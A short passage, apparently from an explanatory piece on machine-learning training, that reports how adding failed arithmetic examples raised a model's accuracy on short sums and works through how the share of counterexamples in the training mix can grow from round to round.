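Accuracy on short sums rose from 98.2% to 99.4%, with no sign that the new examples harmed the original skill. Keeping the original examples may have helped, but Vejendla did not test a version that dropped them. Training draws evenly from everything collected, so the share of counterexamples can change sharply from one round to the next. With 98.2% accuracy on short sums, the first round would find about 900 failures, or 8% of the enlarged training set. If half of the 50,000 sums in the next round failed and passed the duplicate filter, counterexamples would make up 72%.
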